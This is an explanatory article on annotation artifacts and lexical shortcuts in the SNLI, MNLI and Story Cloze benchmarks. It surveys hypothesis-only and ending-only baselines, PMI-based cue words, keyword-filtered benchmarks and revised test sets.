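# Lexical shortcuts in keyword-filtered language benchmarks, and the study of annotation artifacts

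## What are lexical shortcuts, annotation artifacts and keyword filters?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the answer is "neutral". In one item, the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The recorded answer, or label, is contradiction, which a reader can work out by comparing the sentences, since a woman who sells sticks takes money for them. A reader who sees only the hypothesis can also make a decent guess, because people asked to write a false sentence about a scene often put a "not" in it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) use this item to illustrate the habit in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.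 They also trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it found the right label for about two thirds of those in the dataset, where guessing would get one third.

Researchers use datasets of this kind as benchmarks. They run a model on the items, count the correct answers and treat the score as a measure of some skill. If an item's wording gives away its label, part of the score may reflect something other than that skill. Researchers also make new benchmarks by searching an old dataset for listed words, for example keeping only the items with a time word to test reasoning about time. The new benchmark inherits the old dataset's patterns of wording, and the search can change how strongly those patterns predict the label.

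### How workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

The item about the bamboo sticks comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it because most existing NLI datasets were too small to train neural networks on, and they described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The premises are photo captions, nearly all from an older collection called Flickr30k. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors"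 as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

This procedure keeps the three labels in almost equal numbers, but the writer knows the label before writing the hypothesis, so the label can affect the wording. To check their data, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about a tenth of the pairs. They kept a label if at least three of the five judgements agreed, which happened in 98% of cases. This is a good test of whether each label is correct, but it doesn't test whether some subjects, such as people sleeping, appear too often in the contradictions as a whole.

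MNLI, the Multi-Genre corpus, repeats the procedure on more varied text. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) objected that SNLI hardly ever calls for reasoning about time, belief or possibility, because captions describe concrete scenes. Their 433,000 pairs draw premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The wording of the prompt varied with the genre, but as before, workers (387 in all) wrote three sentences for each premise, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. MNLI should therefore contain more items about time than SNLI.

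### Choosing the end of a story

The other task that matters here is the Story Cloze Test, which *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced to test everyday common sense. Each item has a four-sentence story and two possible endings, and the model has to pick the right one. In one story, Karen gets a roommate in her first year of college, who invites her to a concert. Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate", and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate".

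The stories come from ROCStories, about 50,000 five-sentence stories that Mechanical Turk workers had written for the same project. To build the test, the researchers took 13,500 of them, removed the last sentence of each, and asked a worker to write a right and a wrong ending. Each ending had to share a character with the story and make sense on its own, so that no one could spot the wrong ending just because it was odd. Three other workers then rated every completed story for coherence, and the researchers kept the 3,742 cases with unanimous ratings.

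As with SNLI, the writer knew which ending was supposed to be wrong. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) found that wrong endings contained more negative language, such as "hates", among other differences. Karen's hatred of her roommate fits this pattern. The same person wrote both endings of a pair, so differences between writers cannot explain the pattern.

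### Cues, artifacts and shortcuts

A lexical cue is a word or short phrase whose presence or absence helps to predict the label. For example, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses were in hypotheses labeled contradiction. Most captions describe people doing things, and a worker in a hurry can contradict nearly any activity by writing that the person is sleeping. Not every cue is a defect, though. "Animal" is associated with entailment in SNLI partly because a dog is an animal, and knowing this is part of what NLI is supposed to test.

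An annotation artifact is a pattern that enters a dataset during writing or labelling and helps predict the labels without the skill the dataset is meant to test. The pattern can be a word or another feature, such as length. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones, probably because workers added a detail, such as a purpose, that the caption doesn't specify. Some artifacts may come from the instructions given to workers. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI, and both ideas appear in the instructions' sample answer about the two dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the sample primed the workers.

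Each item can still be correct. The fault is in the distribution of items, so checking them one at a time does not find it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people reason about examples one by one, while a learning algorithm picks up whatever recurs across thousands of them.

A model may turn such patterns into a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on a dataset without the skill the dataset is meant to test. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes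 moved elsewhere. It had learned positions, which an ordinary test set would not have exposed, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so any quirk of the first is also in the second. "Answer contradiction if the hypothesis contains a negation" is a lexical shortcut of the same kind, and it works about as well on SNLI's test items as on its training items.

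Cues and artifacts are properties of data, while a shortcut is a property of a model, so a dataset can contain many artifacts that a particular model doesn't use.

### Measuring what the wording gives away

The usual check is a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only part of each item. As Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers choose which part to use, reduce every training and test item to that part, then train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set and test it on the reduced test set. For NLI, the part is normally the hypothesis. For the Story Cloze Test, it is the pair of endings without the story.

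The result should at least be compared with the majority baseline, the score obtained by always giving the most common label. In SNLI that is about 34%, because the labels are nearly balanced, but it can be much higher in other datasets. It is 85% on Add-one RTE, a small dataset that tests whether adding an adjective to a noun preserves the truth of a sentence. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues scored exactly the same on that dataset because it gave every item the same label, so its high score is not evidence of artifacts.

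When a partial-input baseline clearly beats the majority baseline, the items can to some extent be solved in a way nobody intended. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) puts it, such a baseline shows that a cue exists, "not that models use it". A low score does not rule out shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. No hypothesis-only classifier can beat chance on it, yet a model that sees the whole item can read the answer from the premise. Researchers still routinely use this check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models given only the hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the hypotheses alone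 don't give away the answers, at least to those two models, but the premise and hypothesis together still might.

To find out which words are responsible, researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and 30 of them contain "not": 24 contradictions, 4 neutral hypotheses and 2 entailments. Then p(not, contradiction) is 24/300, or 0.08. Since p(not) is 0.1 and p(contradiction) is 1/3, the joint probability would be about 0.033 if the word and the label were independent. The ratio of 0.08 to this value is 2.4, and its natural logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is about 0.88. For "not" and entailment, the ratio is 0.2 and the PMI is about −1.6. A PMI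 of zero would mean that the word's presence doesn't change the probability of the label.

Raw PMI favours rare words. If "trombone" occurred once in the 300 hypotheses, in a contradiction, its ratio would be 3 and its PMI about 1.1, higher than that of "not", although one occurrence is too little evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. A word with counts of 1, 0 and 0 across the labels then has 101, 100 and 100, which are nearly equal, while a word with thousands of occurrences keeps most of its skew. Even so, the words at the top of their lists were not very frequent. Workers had many different habits, and no single word accounts for much of a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy.

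### Writing and selection

The cues described so far come from how people wrote the items, but selecting items afterwards can also create cues, even if the writers were careful. Gururangan and colleagues give an example in their discussion of repairs. "No" is a strong sign of contradiction, so one might delete every contradiction that contains it. In the remaining items, "no" would occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could use it to rule out contradiction.

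The effect can be extreme when the classes come from different sources. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news in which the real articles all come from one news agency and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only the "subject" field made no errors, because the two classes have no subject labels in common, a cue that came entirely from how the articles were collected. A milder form of the problem appears in research on abusive language. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that bias was most noticeable in datasets built by focused rather than random sampling.

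A keyword filter selects the items in a dataset that contain at least one word from a list. The dataset it searches is the pool, and the items it selects are the kept set, which becomes the new benchmark. Wang and Zhao (2023) used time words to filter items from SNLI, MNLI and the story data for *TRAM*, a benchmark of ten datasets for reasoning about time.

Two MNLI items show how keyword filters for time can go wrong. The first has a premise that begins "Now, as children tend their gardens" and the hypothesis "All of the children love working in their gardens". A filter that includes "now" would keep this item, but its label, neutral, depends on "all" and "love", not on time. The second pairs "Met my first girlfriend that way" with "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", a contradiction. A filter that includes "until" or "later" would keep it, and time does matter to its meaning.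 But the hypothesis also contains a negation, which may be because "not until" is so common in English. Filtering for "until" can therefore also select for negation, and bring in any association between negation and particular labels in the pool.

How good a benchmark score looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. A model that gets 90% on a benchmark with three balanced labels beats the majority baseline of 33% by 57 points. But if a hypothesis-only classifier gets 60%, the wording of the hypothesis could account for all but 30 points of the model's score. This concern still applies to current systems. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found that eight large language models, tested with the nouns removed, kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items written without its cues. If the benchmark has been filtered, the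 baseline has to be trained and tested on the kept set, because a baseline that gets 60% there might have got 50% or 70% in the pool, depending on which words were on the list.

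## How much of SNLI and MNLI can be answered from the hypothesis alone?

Three papers from 2018 independently reported that a classifier can often predict the correct NLI label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

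MNLI has two test sets. The "matched" set uses the same five genres as the training data (fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides), and the "mismatched" set uses five others, including fundraising letters and the 9/11 report. fastText scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, while always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%. The cues therefore help less in MNLI than in SNLI, but they work nearly as well in new genres. This suggests that most of the cues come from how people write hypotheses, not from what the texts are about.

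The other two papers used different classifiers and got similar results. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reported 63.3% on SNLI with Naive Bayes, a much simpler method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Tsuchiya's classifier correctly labeled 68% of the entailed hypotheses and 61% of both the neutral and the contradictory ones, so its success did not depend on spotting negations in contradictions.

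Some of these right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a classifier uses a decisive cue to label a share k of the items correctly and picks one of the three labels at random for the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/3, so a score of 67.0% implies a k of about 50%, and 53.9% implies about 31%. Real cues are rarely decisive, so these estimates are rough, but they are probably closer than the raw scores to the share of items whose hypothesis reveals the label.

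A better classifier may also find cues that fastText misses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, got 72% on part of SNLI with BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of other text. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports only 57.7% for its hypothesis-only model. The data are essentially the same, so a low score may just mean that the classifier was weak.

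### Cue words and the habits behind them

To find out what fastText might be using, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their PMI with each label. They think workers relied on a few quick ways to write each kind of hypothesis.

The simplest way to write a contradiction is to deny something in the premise. For a caption describing an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, one worker wrote "Nobody wears a cap". "No" is in 1.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MNLI's, and "never" is in 5.0% of MNLI's. Another method is to replace a detail with something incompatible. "Sleeping" is in 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and "cat" is in 1.3%, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. A worker who saw "Three dogs racing on racetrack" wrote "Three cats race on a track". "Naked", further down the list, contradicts any description of clothing.

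Entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer than their premises. Workers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For a premise about men and boys playing frisbee in a grassy area, Gururangan and colleagues give the hypothesis "People play frisbee outdoors", which omits the ages, the sexes and the grass. "Outside" appears in 8.0% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses. In MNLI, where the premises are less visual, the words most strongly associated with entailment include "some", "something", "sometimes" and "various".

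Neutral hypotheses need a detail that is plausible but not stated in the premise. Adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" supply one, as do superlatives such as "favorite" and phrases that give a reason or purpose. For a premise about a group of excited athletes in a huddle, one worker wrote "They are huddled together because they are working together". "Because" appears in 4.1% of MNLI's neutral hypotheses.

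These habits also affect the length of hypotheses. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI, and very long sentences there may even be more likely to be entailed. Williams and colleagues found that entailment was the most common label (42%) for sentences with more than 20 words.

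Williams and colleagues had already noticed the link between negation and contradiction when they released MNLI. They found negation in 31% of the items they tagged, and 48% of those were contradictions. Time terms, such as "today" and the names of months, were in 36% of the items, but the most common label among those, neutral, made up only 35%, barely more than the third expected by chance. An average over many words can hide large differences between them, though. "Sometimes" and "never" are both about time, but in MNLI "sometimes" is one of the words most strongly tied to entailment and "never" is one of those most strongly tied to contradiction.

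### Many weak cues

A single word adds little to a hypothesis-only score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a classifier's only rule were that "sleeping" signals contradiction. The word appears in 3.2% of contradictions, or a little over 1% of all hypotheses. On those items, the rule would raise accuracy from about a third to more than four fifths, which adds roughly 0.6 percentage points to the overall score. fastText beat the majority baseline by almost 33 points, a gain that would take about fifty cues of this strength. Proebsting and Poliak gave a Naive Bayes classifier only the ten most informative words in SNLI, and it barely beat the majority baseline.

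Because the cues are rare, their rankings also depend on how one treats small counts. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count, and phrase counts from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) show how much this matters. "Nobody has" occurs 340 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in contradictions. Adding 100 for each label gives 440 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two, so the share of contradictions drops from 100% to 69%. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, and the same correction lowers its share only to 82%, so it would rank above "nobody has". A list of top words made this way therefore leaves out many cues that a classifier could use.

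### Did the instructions plant the cues?

Workers may have picked up some of their habits from SNLI's sample answers about the two dogs, which resemble the workers' answers in more than the words "animals" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues point out that the sample entailment also omits the number of dogs, and that the neutral sample adds a purpose. The sample contradiction puts the pets on a couch. In Proebsting and Poliak's counts, "couch" is the fourth most frequent of the SNLI words that reliably mark contradictions. It occurs 477 times, and 81% of those occurrences are in contradictions.

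The resemblance suggests that the example influenced workers, but a couch is also an obvious choice for contradicting a caption about someone running. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of such influence from 14 other benchmarks, most of them for question answering and none for NLI. For each benchmark, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common wording pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the finished dataset. On average, about 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected items followed the pattern. In MC-TACO, a benchmark about time, the example questions about duration all used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions that workers wrote. "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, but when Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples for MC-TACO and one other benchmark,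 the dominant pattern was much less frequent without them. Gururangan and colleagues made no such comparison for SNLI.

MNLI's instructions had five versions, and each premise came with examples from its own genre. This may be one reason the cues in MNLI are weaker than in SNLI, but MNLI's premises are also more varied, and the published scores are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, including the sample answers, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had them write new hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. BERT classifiers trained on these hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. Some of the cues were clearly copied from the sample answers. The sample entailment starts with "There", and in Mistral's training hypotheses "There" occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments.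 The pattern is weaker in the human-written hypotheses. By Román Jaimes's count, 65% of the occurrences of "there are" in SNLI are in entailments.

Copying doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions, although no sample mentions swimming. It used the word to contradict all kinds of captions, much as the workers had used "sleeping". A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on other human ones (72%). The models learned to write from human text, so their hypotheses are not independent evidence, but these results still make it unlikely that the cues are just due to careless workers on Mechanical Turk. Any writer asked many thousands of times for a sentence that is definitely false seems likely to repeat themselves. The models' hypotheses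 were less varied than the human ones, and ten words were enough to label over 60% of each model's.

### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the same hypothesis-only network on ten datasets to find out which ways of building an NLI dataset leave such cues. They sorted the datasets into three groups. In "elicited" datasets (SNLI and MNLI), people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In "judged" datasets, people labeled pairs assembled by other means, usually automatically. In "recast" datasets, a program turned the annotations of an older dataset into labeled pairs.

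| Dataset | Group | Source of the hypotheses | Items | Hypothesis only | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | workers, for a given label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (matched) | elicited | workers, for a given label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | judged | science questions turned into statements | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | judged | programs that generate likely facts | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
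| SICK | judged | rules applied to existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | judged | premises with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | recast | templates about participants in an event | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | recast | premises with a word replaced | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
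| DPR | recast | premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gains on SNLI and MNLI, but Poliak and colleagues found no clear pattern linking how a dataset was built to the result. The network also beat the baseline on two of the recast datasets, for reasons that have little to do with workers' habits.

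One of these is SPR, where each hypothesis is a claim that a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient. The network correctly labeled "Experts were sentient" as entailed and "The campaign was sentient" as not entailed. Anyone could do this without a premise, since experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because the model is using a regularity of the world. In FN+, the cue seems to be bad grammar. A program made the false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that has a different meaning, which could turn "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed.

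The four datasets without gains are also the smallest, with at most 10,000 items each, while the others have at least 25,000. A network trained on a few thousand sentences may fail to learn weak cues, so these results are poor evidence that the datasets have none. Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK has the same weakness. Both datasets draw on Flickr captions and have very similar vocabulary, but workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-made rules produced SICK's. Tsuchiya suggests that this difference may explain why Naive Bayes gained 29 points on SNLI and nothing on SICK, where it answered "neutral" for all but 8 of the 4,927 test items. But the classifier had only 4,500 training pairs for SICK, compared with about 549,000 for SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2014 report by Lai and Hockenmaier that negation and some other lexical features predict the labels in SICK.

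Counts for single words are more helpful here. Poliak and colleagues used the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

PMI is the logarithm of this share divided by the label's overall share, so with balanced labels the two measures rank words in the same order. To handle rare words, Poliak and colleagues dropped those with fewer than five occurrences instead of smoothing. They then ordered the most skewed of the remaining words by frequency, since a common word can affect more items. The first word in their list for SNLI contradictions is "sleeping", with 108 occurrences and a share of 88%. For MPE it is "sitting", with 88 occurrences and a share of 51%. The counts are similar, so sample size alone doesn't explain the difference, and MPE's words do seem to predict the label less well.

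Poliak and colleagues find words like "sleeping" unsurprising and do not think they invalidate a dataset. They compare them to the answers in psychological studies where people list the typical features of things, which are often the same from person to person. They recommend that new NLI models have to beat the hypothesis-only score rather than the majority baseline.

### The same cues in later work

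These results are several years old, but researchers still use the data. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on the development sets of SNLI and MNLI, and the product-of-experts paper from April 2026 trains and tests on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues released separate test sets of the items that fastText got wrong, and full NLI models scored much lower on them. The original items are unchanged.

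Newer methods keep finding the same patterns in these datasets. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much information about the label a given type of model can extract from the text, then removes individual words to see which removals reduce it most. For SNLI, this recovered many of the words on the 2018 lists.

Román Jaimes looked for two-word phrases instead, as part of a method for retraining models to ignore them. A common way to score a phrase is to multiply its PMI with a label by the number of times the two occur together. In SNLI this puts "in the" at the top of the list for contradiction, because it occurs 33,127 times, even though only 42% of those are contradictions. Román Jaimes replaced the count with its logarithm:

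score(phrase, label) = log count(phrase, label) × log [ p(label | phrase) / p(label) ]

Frequency then matters less, and "nobody is" ranks first, with 1,784 occurrences, all in contradictions. This makes sense because photo captions nearly always describe someone doing something, so a sentence claiming that nobody is doing it will be false. But the phrase appears in only about 1% of SNLI's 183,187 training contradictions. The table compares some of these phrases with single words from Proebsting and Poliak, who counted capitalized words separately. Each percentage is the share of a word or phrase's occurrences that have the label in the first column.

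| Label | Single words (Proebsting and Poliak) | Two-word phrases (Román Jaimes) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Humans" 95%, "least" 92%, "activity" 83% | "a human" 93%, "at least" 93%, "is outdoors" 88% |
| Neutral | "first" 87%, "tall" 85%, "sad" 81% | "tall human" 100%, "sad man" 97%, "first time" 91% |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" 93%, "sleeping" 84%, "couch" 81% | "nobody is" 100%, "watching tv" 94%, "is sleeping" 86% |

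The phrases often predict the label more reliably than the words they contain, and they suggest where some cues came from. "Tall human" occurs 587 times and is almost always neutral. Few people would call someone a tall human, so the phrase probably came from a handful of workers who repeatedly changed a man or woman to a "human", as one might for an entailment, and then added a height that the caption doesn't mention. Bowman and colleagues noticed a few cases of workers reusing the same sentence for many captions, and added a warning to the task's FAQ.

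Several phrases associated with neutral hypotheses are about time. "First time" is neutral in 91% of its 458 occurrences, "going to" in 77% of 2,047, "waiting for" in 75% of 2,994 and "about to" in 71% of 2,506. A photo caption rarely describes what will happen next, so a worker who needs a sentence that might be true can write about what someone is going to do.

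## Can the right ending of a story be picked without reading the story?

A classifier that sees only the two endings of a Story Cloze item picks the right one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the rough calculation used above for SNLI, adjusted for two options instead of three, the endings alone would reveal the answer in about 45% of items. That is slightly less than in SNLI (50%) and more than in MNLI (31%), even though Story Cloze's designers took more precautions and its cues are harder to see.

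### Two writing jobs

For ROCStories, Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted realistic stories about daily life in which one event leads to another. They let workers choose their own topics because this had worked best in trial runs. Each story needed a clear beginning and end with something happening in between, and each sentence could have at most 70 characters. The instructions paired bad stories with corrected versions. In one pair, a puppy loses a basketball game to a kitten, and the corrected version replaces the animals with Bill and Sam. The 932 workers who passed a short qualification test and wrote stories earned an average of 26 cents per story, and one of them wrote 3,057.

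In a separate job, 282 workers wrote the endings in the test for about 10 cents per pair. They were finishing someone else's story, so even the right ending is usually not the one the story's author wrote. After the coherence ratings, the researchers randomly split the remaining cases into a validation set and a test set of 1,871 each.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues also checked whether the endings were equally plausible without the story. One program counted search engine hits for each ending's main event and chose the ending with more hits. It scored 52.0%, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the first ending. The best of their other systems, a neural network that compared each ending with the story, scored 58.5%. The researchers concluded that a high score would require some deeper understanding of stories.

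But none of these programs had been trained on labeled pairs of endings. The training stories have only good endings, so they include no examples of what workers write when asked for a bad one. Researchers soon began training instead on the validation set, which has 1,871 wrong endings. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) reports that this gives higher scores.

### Telling endings apart by style

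The two jobs produced three kinds of endings, which Schwartz and colleagues call original, right and wrong. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the original ending, she feels flattered and asks him on a date. The second worker's right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance", and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected".

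Schwartz and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights, on single endings without their stories. Its features were the number of words, strings of four characters, and sequences of one to five words. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech, which hides most of the content but keeps the sentence structure. The classifier told right endings from wrong ones 64.5% of the time, original from right ones 68.5%, and original from wrong ones 75.6%, where chance was 50% for each pair.

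The actual test guarantees one right ending per pair, so when the classifier gave both endings the same label, they flipped the label with lower confidence. This raised accuracy to 72.4%. An increase of about this size is expected, because ranking two endings is easier than judging one. If the classifier's scores for right and wrong endings followed two bell curves of equal width, 64.5% accuracy on single endings would correspond to about 70% on pairs.

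The differences in wording are small. Original endings average 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Wrong endings contain fewer pronouns and are more likely to start with a name and end with a noun. Right endings are more likely to contain "and", an adjective or an infinitive such as "to leave", and to end with a past-tense verb. Exclamation marks are a strong sign of an original ending, perhaps because people are more enthusiastic about their own stories.

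*Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the difference in tone. VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, gave right endings an average score of 0.146 and wrong ones 0.011, though a second program found no significant difference. "Not", "n't" and "pizza" were more common in wrong endings. Sharma and colleagues suspect that workers who needed a wrong object used the first common one that came to mind, much as SNLI's workers wrote "cat" for "dog".

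Length and tone by themselves are nearly useless for picking the right ending. Sharma and colleagues built EndingReg, a classifier that uses only the endings. It scored 71.5% with all its features, 69.7% with just the word sequences, and 50.3% with just length, tone and grammatical complexity.

### How this differs from NLI

The story cues tend to be common and unreliable, unlike many SNLI cues, such as "sleeping", which are rare but reliable. In Schwartz and colleagues' classifier, the feature with the most weight for wrong endings is a name at the start, but 55% of all endings start with one. Since the whole classifier is right only 64.5% of the time, many right endings must start with a name too. A list of suspicious words would miss most of these cues, since word sequences gave 61.2% accuracy with nearly all the content words hidden.

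The cause also differs somewhat from that in NLI, where the label affects what the hypothesis is about. The label affects what wrong endings are about too, but this can't explain the difference between original and right endings, since both are sensible conclusions. Schwartz and colleagues attribute that difference to the writing task, because finishing your own story is different from finishing a stranger's. Some cues form a scale, such as starting with a name, which suggests a right ending when the alternative is an original one but a wrong ending when the alternative is a right one.

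They suggest that each task puts the writer in a different state of mind, and note that lies also tend to be shorter and have fewer pronouns than true statements. But they didn't measure anyone's state of mind, and they say the idea needs more testing. The original and right endings also came from different jobs with different rules, and mostly from different people, so some of the 68.5% may reflect who was writing. Comparing right and wrong endings is safer because the same person wrote both. But one worker wrote 1,461 of the 13,500 pairs, and a random split can put that worker's habits in both the training and the test data.

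If the task affects how people write, better instructions might help. COPA, an older test of common sense, asks which of two short sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Its writers had to be brief and avoid names and slang, and Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored only 53.2% on it. But COPA has just 1,000 items, so the classifier may have had too little training data.

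### How much did the story add?

In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) independently found the same weakness. Their neural network scored 72.5% when given only the endings. Adding the story raised the score by about two points, to 74.7%, which was about as good as any system at the time.

A model that had never seen a wrong ending could still get something from the story. Schwartz and colleagues trained a language model, which estimates the probability of a text, on about 100,000 ROCStories. Choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story was right only 55% of the time, partly because some sentences are more probable than others in any context. Dividing by the ending's probability without the story corrects for this:

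score(ending) = p(ending | story) / p(ending)

The logarithm of this score is the PMI between the story and the ending. Using the score raised accuracy to 67.7%, still lower than the style classifier's accuracy without the story. Combining the score with the style classifier gave 75.2%, a record at the time.

### The revised test

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting better endings. In the first, workers again wrote both endings, but had to keep them on the same subject, within two words of each other in length and, if possible, similar in tone. In the second, the story's original ending served as the right one, and another worker made the wrong one by editing it so that the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original length, and workers could not simply add "not".

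Original and wrong endings had been the easiest kinds to tell apart, but the second method makes them differ less in style, because an edited sentence keeps much of the original's structure. EndingReg scored 70.9% on endings from the first method, so asking workers to watch their length and tone had achieved very little. It scored 69.5% on endings from the second. Sharma and colleagues chose the second method and kept only the cases on which three raters agreed. This left 1,571 cases each for validation and testing, and EndingReg scored 64.4% on the new test set. Most of the drop from 71.5% therefore came after the trial of the two methods, and the raters' filtering may have caused some of it.

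The best earlier system, by Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth, dropped much more, from 77.6% to 60.8%, which is below a classifier given only the endings. The system uses the sequence of events, the changes in mood and the topic of the whole story, but Sharma and colleagues concluded that it had relied on biases in the endings. The revised test isn't harder for every method, since a simple comparison of the average word meanings in the story and the ending improved from 53.9% to 59.4%.

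EndingReg's score also understated the remaining cues. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) added a component to the pretrained network BERT that compares the two endings. Given only the endings, the model scored 80.6% on the original test and 69.1% on the revised one.

| System | Input | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
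| EndingReg (Sharma and colleagues) | endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth | story and endings | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| BERT-based (Cui and colleagues) | endings | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| BERT-based (Cui and colleagues) | story and endings | 90.1% | 82.0% |

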